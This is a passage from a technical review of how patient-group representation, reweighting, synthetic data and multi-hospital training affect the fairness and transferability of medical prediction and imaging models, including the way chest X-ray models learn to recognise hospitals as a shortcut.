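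The linear relationship between a group's share of the training data and performance also depends on the measure used. When Meissen and colleagues calculated the ordinary AUROC within each group, it did not improve as the group's share rose. Adding images of a group lowered its anomaly scores, which reduced its false alarms at a common threshold, but did not help the detector rank the group's sick members above its healthy ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group might achieve part of the same effect, although the researchers point out that hospitals do not always know a patient's group.

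### When a group's share matters

Alloula and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters in some experiments and not in others. They trained models on a random part of a dataset, then trained the last layer further on sets of fixed size in which a group's share varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The medical tasks were detecting pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR and classifying skin lesions in HAM10000, a collection from several sources.

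The models detected effusion in older patients equally well whether the further training used only older patients or none. But on skin lesions from one of the sources, accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower if the further training included no images from that source. None of three common explanations predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share: a small share of the original training data, poor initial performance, and an unusual disease rate. For example, X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but adding more of them did not help.

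The difference in how the model represented the groups was a better predictor. Before its last layer, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. The researchers compared these lists between two groups, separately for patients with and without the disease, using the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions, ranging from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

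They also proved a limit on what rebalancing can do. Take two versions of a model that differ only in the last layer, because developers trained that layer on different mixes of two groups. If the distance between the groups is at most ε, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If the distance between the two groups is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix of the groups can shift either group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. The proof covers only the last layer, but when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch, the distance also predicted how sensitive the models were to a group's share of the training data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. The effects were up to ten times as large as in the main experiment, partly because the models in that experiment had already seen every group before the further training.

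The largest distances were usually between types of image, such as different X-ray views, rather than between demographic groups. For two radiology foundation models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, but balancing by view or procedure raised average accuracy in the groups by two or three percentage points.

Underrepresentation is therefore a likely cause of a gap when the training data include few patients from a group and the model can distinguish their images from those of other patients, as with the UK Biobank heart scans. It does not explain a gap that persists when groups have equal shares of the data, or one that stays the same when researchers change the group's share. Alloula and colleagues (2025) caution that even if the split between White and non-White patients makes no difference, the share of a particular ethnic group among the non-White patients may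 still matter.

### Copying and reweighting patients

Recruiting patients is slow, so developers often work with the records they already have. They can copy the records of an underrepresented group or give them more weight in training. The two methods are nearly equivalent, because ten copies of a record add ten times its error to the total that training minimises, as does a weight of ten.

Neither method adds information. Suppose a dataset contains 100 patients from a group and 20 of them died. The estimated death rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points. Ten copies of each record make 1,000 rows with 200 deaths, and a program that treats the rows as separate patients will report a margin of 2.5 points. The true margin is still about 8 points, because the data cover only 100 patients.

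Copying can nevertheless change a model. If two groups have to share a single coefficient for creatinine, as in the earlier example, extra weight on the smaller group moves the coefficient towards the value that fits that group best. This reduces the bias term of the group's error but not the variance term. If the model has separate coefficients for each group, the extra weight has no effect, since multiplying a group's total error by ten does not change which coefficients minimise it.

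Heavy weights also add uncertainty. Suppose 900 training patients come from one group and 100 from the other, and the developer weights them so that each group counts for half. If errors vary equally within both groups, the weighted average error is as uncertain as one from 180 patients in each group, or 360 in total. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that, unless the weights match how much errors vary within each group, some other division of the same number of patients gives the same average with less uncertainty. In their experiments on skin lesions, reweighting methods helped most when one group was nearly absent and helped less as the mix improved. A well-chosen training set helped more than reweighting did.

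### Copying only the deaths in one group

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more selective form of copying. Most datasets contain few deaths, and very few among small groups. The method takes one group, such as Black patients, and copies only the records of those who died. It adds up to 19 extra copies in steps, trains a model at each step and keeps the one that does best on separate validation data. Doctors would then use that model only for patients from that group.

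The researchers tested the method on four prediction tasks. One was predicting death in hospital using MIMIC-III (14,681 training records, 9.6% of them from Black patients). Another was predicting five-year survival after breast cancer using SEER, a US cancer registry (199,000 training records). An ordinary model identified 61% of the hospital deaths overall but only 50% of those among Black patients. But a group's small share of the data did not always lead to poor performance. In the breast-cancer task, the model performed about as well for men, who made up 0.6% of the data, as for women.

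Selective copying increased the share of hospital deaths that the model correctly predicted in four groups for which the ordinary model had performed poorly. The relative increases ranged from 6% to 38%. For patients aged 90 or over, the share rose from 51% to 66%. In the breast-cancer data, the share of deaths correctly predicted among Asian patients rose from 62% to 78%. As expected, giving the same records extra weight worked about as well as copying them.

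Much of this gain may come from the model predicting higher risks rather than more accurate ones. If 10% of a group's patients die, the odds of death are 1 to 9. With three copies of each death record, the odds become 3 to 9, and a model trained on these records will put the average risk near 25%. More patients then cross the threshold, including more of those who will survive. For patients under 30, the method lowered the average of the accuracy among deaths and the accuracy among survivors, because the model produced more false alarms.

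Afrose and colleagues' cross-tests also give some reason to doubt that each group needs its own model. When they applied models made for one group to another, a group's own model caught the most deaths (or other rare outcomes) in 16 of 24 comparisons. But for hospital deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients, the best model was the one made for Black patients. A model trained on only one group's records did worse than the ordinary model on almost every measure, which shows how much small groups depend on other groups' data.

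### Synthetic patients

Developers can also invent patients. SMOTE, a widely used method, takes two similar patients with the rarer outcome and places a new one at a random point between them:

new patient = x + u(x′ − x).

Here x and x′ are the two patients' features and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If one patient is 60 with a creatinine of 1.0 and the other is 70 with 2.0, the record halfway between them has an age of 65 and a creatinine of 1.5. Nobody has observed this patient, so the new record is a guess that patients between two known cases have the same outcome as those cases. If the guess is right, the record smooths the model's predictions.

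Afrose and colleagues compared their own method with SMOTE and two related methods, ADASYN and Gamma. None of these three substantially reduced the racial and age gaps in predicting hospital deaths, and Gamma was among those that widened some gaps. In the breast-cancer data, SMOTE slightly reduced the share of deaths correctly predicted among Hispanic and Asian patients and those in their forties. These methods were at a disadvantage because they add cases from the whole population, which is mostly White.

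Programs that generate whole X-rays or patient records have the same limit. A generator trained on 100 patients from a group can recombine those patients' features, but it cannot reveal a sign of disease that none of them had. It can add new information only if it was also trained on other data. Its usefulness then depends on how well those data represent the group, which developers can check only on real patients.

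### Do bias-reduction methods help in general?

Because a method that reduces unequal performance on one dataset may fail on another, *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared ten such methods with ordinary training on ten collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and brain scans. One method was resampling, which shows the model every group equally often. Another, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), minimises error in whichever group the model currently does worst on. Others try to remove information about sex, age or race from the features the model uses.

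After more than 7,000 training runs, none of the ten methods was significantly better than ordinary training, whether for the worst-served group, the gap between groups or overall performance. The same was true when the researchers tested models on data from another hospital or scanner. Some methods may still have modest effects that the experiments could have missed, since they used only ten collections, some with only a few hundred scans. A method called SWAD, which averages many versions of a model saved during training, ranked first for the worst-served group and overall, though not significantly ahead of ordinary training.

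Changing how the final model is chosen is simpler, and it did make a significant difference. Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best average result. They can instead discard any version that another beats in every group, then choose the remaining version that does best for its worst-served group. This improved that group's AUROC without a significant loss overall. It requires no new patients, but the validation data must include enough patients from each group.

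Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) tried several of these methods in more detail on one task in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*. They trained a network to recognise people with high blood pressure, using 80,966 photographs of the back of the eye from UK Biobank. Its AUROC was 0.71 overall but varied by about 0.15 between age groups and 0.10 between the centres where volunteers had their eyes photographed.

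The differences between centres are surprising because all the centres used the same type of scanner and a standard procedure, and the groups were evenly represented. In the centre where the model performed worst, 76% of the images came from people with high blood pressure, well within the range of the other centres (69% to 80%). Neither age nor image quality explained the gap. The model's internal features for that centre differed from those for the others, but the researchers could not find out why.

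The table shows the AUROC in the worst-served age group and the worst-served centre. Each age result comes from a model designed to reduce the gap between age groups, and each centre result from one designed to reduce the gap between centres.

| Method | Worst-served age group | Worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.550 | 0.642 |
| Resampling | 0.497 | 0.645 |
| GroupDRO | 0.472 | 0.637 |
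| Separate final layer for each group | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| SWAD | 0.571 | 0.650 |

No method helped consistently. The separate final layers reduced most of the gaps between age groups but not those between centres. Resampling appears to have harmed the worst-served age group, possibly because the network memorised the repeated images. The drop may also be due to chance, because only 2.5% of the images came from people over 70, which leaves about 200 for testing. Giving each group its own threshold raised the lowest detection rate among the age groups from 64% to 77%, but lowered it among the centres from 78% to 76%.

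Recruiting new patients can narrow performance gaps where duplicating existing patients' data does not, provided developers know whom to recruit. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use learning curves from small samples to decide whether to address a gap by adding patients from the disadvantaged group or by changing the outcome measure. In chest X-rays, data collection guided by this method reduced the gaps in AUROC by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis, and did better than training on balanced data. However, a gap can also narrow because performance worsens for the better-served group.

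### What experiments within one collection leave out

In most of these experiments, the training and test patients come from the same collection, so labelling errors can affect both groups, as in the chest X-ray audits. Changing a patient group's share of the training data would neither expose nor correct those errors.

Exchanging patients within a fixed total also differs from merging hospitals' records, which increases the total and brings in the differences between hospitals.

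The skin-lesion images partly show this because ISIC combines several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in one of Rolf and colleagues' experiments, and all of its lesions were benign. On test images from the other studies, a model trained on all the images had an AUROC of 0.890. A model trained without SONIC had an AUROC of 0.905, despite using little more than half as many images. Rolf and colleagues' formula cannot produce that result because it assumes that adding patients never increases a group's error, whoever those patients are.

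## Tests across hospitals: one training site against many

A hospital that buys a prediction model has usually supplied none of the data used to train it. To imitate this situation, researchers train one model on records from a single hospital and another on records from several, then test both on patients from a hospital that contributed to neither. If multi-centre data help, the model trained on several hospitals should predict better for those patients.

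### Leaving a hospital out

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH collection, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUROCs.

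| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The models trained only on NIH or only on Mount Sinai X-rays each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. At Indiana, the model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had the highest AUROC. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so its 95% interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and overlaps much of the Mount Sinai model's (0.674 to 0.838). Zech and colleagues did not compare patient groups, and 39 cases would have been too few to do so.

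Researchers also need to report each hospital's result separately. On a test set that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the model trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931, far above its result at either hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time.

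The researchers then drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of each group had pneumonia. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUROC was about the same on the mixed test set (0.739) and at Indiana (0.732). When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test set and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the rise on the mixed test set clearly brought no benefit at a new hospital.

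A model can also seem to transfer well when it does not. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained a model on eICU to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested it on the Boston hospital's MIMIC-IV data. Its AUROC was slightly higher in Boston (0.77) than on eICU. But a model trained on Boston's own records reached 0.82, because sepsis was easier to predict there. The researchers therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever the new hospital has enough patients.

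### What models lose when they move

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models at each of the ten largest hospitals in eICU and tested them at the others. Each model was a logistic regression, trained on 1,631 stays, that predicted death in hospital from age, vital signs, laboratory results and whether the stay was for planned surgery. The median AUROC at a new hospital was 0.80, and the median loss compared with the training hospital was only 0.02. But the losses varied widely. Models from hospital 73 typically lost 0.09, while some models from other hospitals had a higher AUROC at a new hospital than at the one where they were trained.

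Calibration was worse, with a median calibration slope of 0.85. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones, usually because it has overfitted its training data.

The researchers also compared the false-negative rate for African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as a group with the rate for all other patients. The median difference was 9.3 percentage points. For some pairs of hospitals, the model missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients than among other patients, and for other pairs it missed a smaller share. A good AUROC at the new hospital did not mean that this gap was small.

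Many hospitals already depend on a model from elsewhere. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a sepsis model that used the same coefficients everywhere. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three outside evaluations covering 922,754 patients at 11 sites and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). In one evaluation of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

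In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 in Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Ohio. The original version, running silently, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

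All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients before using it, so these results do not show how well it would work without local training. They also do not show how much local training helped, because Epic had changed the type of model and dealt with known faults in the old one. Even after local training, the model's scores varied in meaning between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory needed one of 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis.

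Wong and colleagues also checked the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and they found no major deviation that would suggest it worked better or worse for any group for other reasons.

### What training on several hospitals adds

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, make perhaps the best case for multi-centre data. They took the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 suitable stays each (50,106 stays in total) and trained a logistic regression on half of them to predict death in hospital. At hospital 73, the largest hospital left out of training, this model had an AUROC of 0.849. A model trained only on hospital 73's own patients had an AUROC of 0.614 with 200 patients and 0.796 with 2,400. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals.

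The model trained on 2,400 local records performed worse than the one trained only on patients from elsewhere, and few hospitals have even that many suitable records for every outcome they want to predict. The outside model had probably learned from about ten times as many patients, so its advantage does not prove that their variety mattered. A hospital choosing between the two would still want the model that performs better.

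The outside model still needed local adjustment. Across the hospitals left out, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, and there were between 56 and 143 actual deaths for every 100 it predicted. Recalibrating the model on some local patients can correct the overall level of predicted risk.

Rockenschaub and colleagues extended the test to three countries. They used 311,400 intensive-care stays from a Dutch dataset (AUMCdb), a Swiss one (HiRID), eICU and MIMIC-IV to study neural networks that predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. The table compares the AUROC of models trained on the same dataset as the test patients with that of models trained on the other three combined.

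| Outcome and test patients | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Swiss | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Death, Boston | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Kidney injury, Swiss | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Kidney injury, Dutch | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The local model did better in all six rows, unlike at hospital 73. These local models had far more data; the smallest dataset contributed 20,636 stays. Outside data therefore seem most useful to a hospital with few records of its own.

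The combined models did about as well as the best model trained on a single outside dataset, with some exceptions for kidney injury. A hospital cannot know in advance which outside dataset will suit it, and a bad choice can make predictions much worse. The Dutch model for kidney injury, for example, had an AUROC 0.21 lower on eICU. Training on all the available datasets avoids having to choose. When the researchers also included the test hospital's own data in training, the model generally did at least as well as one trained on any single dataset.

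However, the combined models often overestimated risk. The researchers also tried five training methods that favour patterns common to all the hospitals, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.68 to 0.75 but lowered it in the other three datasets.

Sabovčik, Ntalianis and colleagues found a larger gain in *Improving predictive performance in incident heart failure using machine learning* (2022). They used six cohorts totalling 30,354 people, of whom 1,068 were hospitalised with heart failure during follow-up. They tested on each cohort in turn, using models trained on one or all of the others. They measured performance with the c-index, the probability that the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two people develops heart failure sooner. When they tested on a Flemish cohort, a gradient-boosting model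 trained on the other five had a c-index of 0.81, while models trained on a single cohort averaged 0.71.

Having more cases could by itself explain much of this gain. Each cohort contributed on average only 178 cases of heart failure for a model with 33 predictors, and flexible methods such as gradient boosting need many more. The gain is also measured against the average single-cohort model, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues compared their combined models with the best single-cohort one.

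Johnson, Rockenschaub, Sabovčik and their respective colleagues all reported averages over all patients. The gains they found could have been larger or smaller for women, very old patients or ethnic minorities. Researchers could not have checked this by ethnicity in the two European intensive-care datasets, because neither records it.

Singh and colleagues measured the gap between ethnic groups after merging hospitals. For each of four US regions, they combined the eICU hospitals, trained a model on 5,000 stays and tested it in the other regions. The median loss in AUROC fell almost to zero, and the calibration slope improved to 0.97. The median difference in false-negative rates between minority patients and the rest fell from 9.3 to 4.0 percentage points. They still concluded that merging had not solved the problem, since the gap remained and varied widely between regions.

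Chance alone would produce gaps of roughly this size, so these figures show neither a clear improvement nor a clear failure. Suppose that 7% of patients die, that 18% belong to minority groups, and that the model misses a quarter of the deaths among both minority patients and the rest. A test set of 1,631 stays would then include only about 20 deaths among minority patients, and the median measured gap would be about 7 points even though the true gap is zero. With 5,000 stays, it would be about 4 points. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the larger test sets.

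### Brain scans: why accuracy falls as samples grow

Griffiths and Birchwood (2020), in *A Synthetic Literature Review on the Management of Emerging Treatment Resistance*, note that psychiatric models based on brain scans tend to be less accurate in studies with more than about 150 participants. They suggest this may be because the participants in larger studies are more varied.

A small study might compare severely ill patients from one clinic with healthy volunteers, exclude anyone with a second illness, and scan everyone on the same machine. The two groups then differ clearly, and little else varies. A large study usually needs several clinics, which bring in milder cases, other illnesses, different scanners and different diagnostic habits. These make the task harder and closer to the one doctors face, so accuracy falls.

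Small studies can also overstate a model's accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy is 65%, a test on 40 people will give a result of 75% or better about one time in eight. With 400 people, this will happen less than once in 10,000 tests. If researchers publish only their best results, the published small studies will report much higher accuracy than the large ones. A drop in accuracy from a single-clinic study to a multi-centre one is therefore not evidence that merging the data harmed the model. Researchers have to test the single-clinic and multi-centre models on the same people to find out whether it did.

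*Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* (Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, 2023) used three collections of brain scans, each combining several studies: iSTAGING for Alzheimer's disease, PHENOM for schizophrenia and ABIDE for autism. The collections are large (a 2021 paper on iSTAGING used 10,216 scans) but unbalanced. Only 13% of ABIDE participants were female, and iSTAGING participants were 8.8% African American and 1.5% Asian American.

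A simple neural network had an AUROC of 0.92 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.57 for autism. Its AUROC differed significantly between most subgroups, and the smallest subgroups did not always have the lowest. The researchers then prepared the data more carefully, for instance by filling in and flagging missing values. They also tuned the settings and combined several types of model. The average AUROC rose to 0.63 for autism and changed little for the other two conditions, but the differences by sex, age, race and original study were no longer significant.

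The number of studies cannot explain why the later models did better than the simple network, because they all learned from the same collections. Even so, people sometimes cite this result in favour of large multi-study datasets, and Wang and colleagues say that it agrees with the case for them. In *Reply to Holm et al* (2023), which answers a letter about the paper, the researchers credit the improvement to well-known safeguards such as careful data preparation. The test participants also came from the same studies as the training participants, so the results do not show how the models would perform at a new clinic.

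Performance may also still be unequal even if the difference is no longer significant. Asian Americans would account for only about 150 of 10,000 scans, or 30 in each of the researchers' five test sets, so a difference would have to be very large to show up in so few people.

Adding other information, such as cognitive test scores and genetic risk factors, raised the average AUROC further, to 0.97 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.87 for schizophrenia and 0.66 for autism. Adding such information reduces what Chen and colleagues call noise. However, the researchers could not show that the extra information improved the AUROC within racial groups.

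*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (2022) examined models that predict behavioural measures from brain imaging. When most of the training participants were White Americans, errors were generally larger for African Americans. Training only on African Americans made predictions for them more accurate than training on White Americans or on an equal mix, but they were still less accurate than predictions for White Americans.

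Underrepresentation therefore explains at most part of this gap. Wu, Li and colleagues (*How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, 2026) looked for other factors in three cohorts of 4,278, 432 and 784 participants. Head movement during the scan, head shape and sex were consistently related to the models' errors on several behavioural measures. If one group moves more in the scanner, predictions for that group may be worse regardless of its share of the training data.

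### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Developers sometimes try to remove a performance gap before they release a model. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a correction carries over to other datasets. The paper is an earlier version of the 2024 study that found information about age, race and sex in imaging models. The team trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to recognise four chest X-ray labels, using ordinary training and five alternatives, some of which aim to make a model fairer. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

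On the Boston images, several methods reduced the differences in error rates between groups. Ordinary models' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Some methods closed this gap with an AUROC similar to that of the ordinary models. For "no finding", though, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, which is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

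Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere too, but models with a small gap between patient groups in Boston did not always have a small gap elsewhere. The researchers calculated the correlation between the gaps in Boston and the gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For five combinations it was negative, so the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. For three more it was positive but below 0.5.

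A short calculation shows how a gap can appear. Write G for the difference in error rates between two groups at the training hospital, and c₁ and c₂ for the increase in each group's error rate at the new hospital. Then

gap at the new hospital = G + c₁ − c₂.

Removing the gap at the training site sets G to zero but does nothing to reduce c₁ and c₂. For example, one model's miss rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 percentage points on CheXpert, the dataset it was trained on. On MIMIC-CXR, the miss rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

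Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model when the developer has data from only one hospital. Averaged over 42 combinations of new site, label and patient characteristic, models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps at the new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the training hospital. Because the researchers trained on one hospital at a time, their results do not show whether training on several hospitals would make fairness more stable.

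Foundation models take varied training data furthest, because developers can pretrain them on many collections. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a large gap between younger and older women in such a model, but it does not show whether pretraining reduced the gap. To find out, researchers would have to compare the foundation model with a model trained on one collection, testing both on patients from a hospital that supplied data to neither.

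### More patients, more variety and better tests

Merging hospitals' records gives developers data on more patients, a more varied mix of patients and more ways to test a model. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others, especially for minority groups.

There is good evidence that training on more patients improves predictions on average. The local model at hospital 73 improved steadily as its training data grew, and the heart-failure cohorts were probably too small on their own. Statistical theory predicts that a minority group will also benefit if the new records include enough of its members and their outcomes follow similar patterns. But none of the tests at new hospitals showed that merging records made predictions more accurate for a particular ethnic group.

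To measure the benefit of variety, researchers would have to train one model on patients from a single hospital and another on the same number of patients from many hospitals. None of the studies above made that comparison. Singh and colleagues came closest, but their regional training sets were about three times as large as their single-hospital ones. The results of Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that similarity matters more than variety itself. Their combined models were trained on more patients, and more varied ones, than the model from the best single dataset, but usually only matched its performance. A minority group may therefore gain most from adding one hospital that treats many similar patients in a similar way.

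Multi-centre data most clearly benefits minority groups when it is used for testing. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) tested APACHE IVa, a widely used score for predicting death in hospital, on 122,919 eICU admissions. The AUROC was 0.89 for Hispanic patients, 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for Asian and White patients. These differences are small, but the dataset was large enough to show that they were unlikely to be due to chance. The score also overestimated deaths in all four groups, with predicted rates of 11% to 12% and actual rates of 8% to 9%.

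The Epic evaluation shows how much additional hospitals can help an audit. In Oregon, only 53 Black patients had sepsis. If the model detected 60% of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 13 percentage points. The four health systems together had 1,824 Black patients with sepsis, which would reduce the margin to about 2 points. Each system had between 30 and 68 Asian patients with sepsis. Together they had 198, which would still leave a margin of about 7 points.

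Combining the counts in this way averages over the health systems, and 90% of the Black patients with sepsis came from Emory and MetroHealth. The model could work well for Black patients in those two systems and badly for those in Oregon, with little effect on the combined figure.

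## Pooling chest X-rays: when the model learns to recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues showed with one pair of hospitals that a network could exploit differences in how common pneumonia was. Compton and colleagues studied how often pooling (training one model on several hospitals' merged data) makes predictions worse. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest, treating each as one hospital.

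For each label, the researchers trained one network on images from a base hospital and another on images from the base hospital plus a second one, then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. This test favours the pooled model, because the other model was trained without any images from the second hospital. There were nine labels: seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding". With four base hospitals and three possible additions to each, there were 108 settings. Every model was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained three times with different random seeds.

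They compared the models by worst-group accuracy, splitting each hospital's patients into those with and without the disease. These four groups are not demographic, so the results do not show whether pooling helps or harms an ethnic minority. The results can still matter to a minority if most of its patients come from one hospital, because errors that depend on the hospital will then affect that minority at a different rate from other patients.

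### How merging creates a shortcut

Pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection is a good example. The counts below are calculated from the number of frontal images and the disease rates that Compton and colleagues report.

| | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 113,000 | 356,000 |
| Images with a pneumonia label | 16,600 | 1,500 | 18,100 |
| Share with the label | 6.82% | 1.31% | 5.1% |
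| Odds of the label | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.053 |

MIMIC-CXR supplies 68% of the merged images but 92% of those labelled with pneumonia, and the odds of that label are 5.5 times higher there. Knowing which hospital an image came from therefore helps predict pneumonia in the merged data, even though it cannot help distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule,

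odds of pneumonia = odds before looking at the lungs × 20.

When a MIMIC-CXR patient and an NIH patient have the same shadow, a model that cannot recognise the hospital starts from the merged odds and gives both a probability of 52%, while one that can gives the MIMIC-CXR patient 59% and the NIH patient 21%. At a threshold of 50%, the first model flags both patients and the second misses the NIH patient.

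The second model's probabilities are more accurate on average as long as the two hospitals' disease rates stay the same, so training rewards the model for recognising the hospital. This harms patients who don't fit their hospital's pattern, especially NIH patients with pneumonia. Their images make up only 0.4% of the merged data, so errors on them add little to the total error that training minimises. At a third hospital the clue may be useless, because a scanner's resemblance to Boston's is no evidence of how common pneumonia is there.

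### What happened when a second hospital was added

Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). The merged datasets were larger, which should have helped. When Compton and colleagues randomly cut them to the size of the base hospital's dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

Pooling often failed to bring the expected benefit, even in a test that favoured the pooled model. However, the 43% is not evidence that pooling usually does harm, because random variation between training runs would lower the result in about half of the settings even if pooling made no difference.

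Adding the NIH collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC-CXR. For most diseases, the lower the disease rate at the added hospital relative to the base hospital, the worse the result. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. If the researchers fitted and checked the regression on the same 108 results, one with that many terms would reach about 0.4 by chance, so the relationship is real but weaker than 0.57 suggests.

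Pooling almost always improved results for cardiomegaly but often worsened them for pneumonia, although the frequency of both diseases differs widely between the hospitals. Cardiomegaly is easier to see, and Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on recognising the hospital when the disease is hard to recognise. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so the typical pneumonia model was wrong about most patients in its worst-served group, with or without pooling.

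### Did the models use the shortcut?

Neural networks can easily recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the source of an image from a square cut out of its centre. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, a network could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. Identifying the exact hospital out of four was harder. Accuracy was 73% with the smallest square and 99% with a square of 128 by 128 pixels.

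A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of models trained only to recognise disease, even for hospitals that had supplied no training data. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy for the disease. As with ethnicity, this does not show that the models used the hospital's identity to recognise disease. In earlier work that the paper cites, even an untrained network with random weights tended to group images by scanner.

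The changes in accuracy are better evidence. Compton and colleagues divided the patients into a shortcut group, whom a guess based on the hospital alone would classify correctly, and a leftover group, whom it would misclassify. In the pneumonia example, the leftover group consists of NIH patients with pneumonia and MIMIC-CXR patients without it. Better recognition of disease should not lower accuracy in any group. Yet in 37 of the 47 harmed settings, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. The worst-performing of the four groups belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47.

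A lower disease rate in the merged data could partly explain these results. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare lowers that rate, so a model may predict lower risks for everybody and miss more disease without recognising any hospital. Accuracy would then fall for sick patients at both hospitals and rise for healthy ones. The comparison does not fully separate this effect from hospital recognition, because the shortcut and leftover groups each combine sick patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other.

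*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained classifiers for microscope slides of tissue on data with increasingly strong correlations between medical centre and label. Performance fell steadily as the correlation rose, for every model and dataset tested.

### Balancing the disease rates

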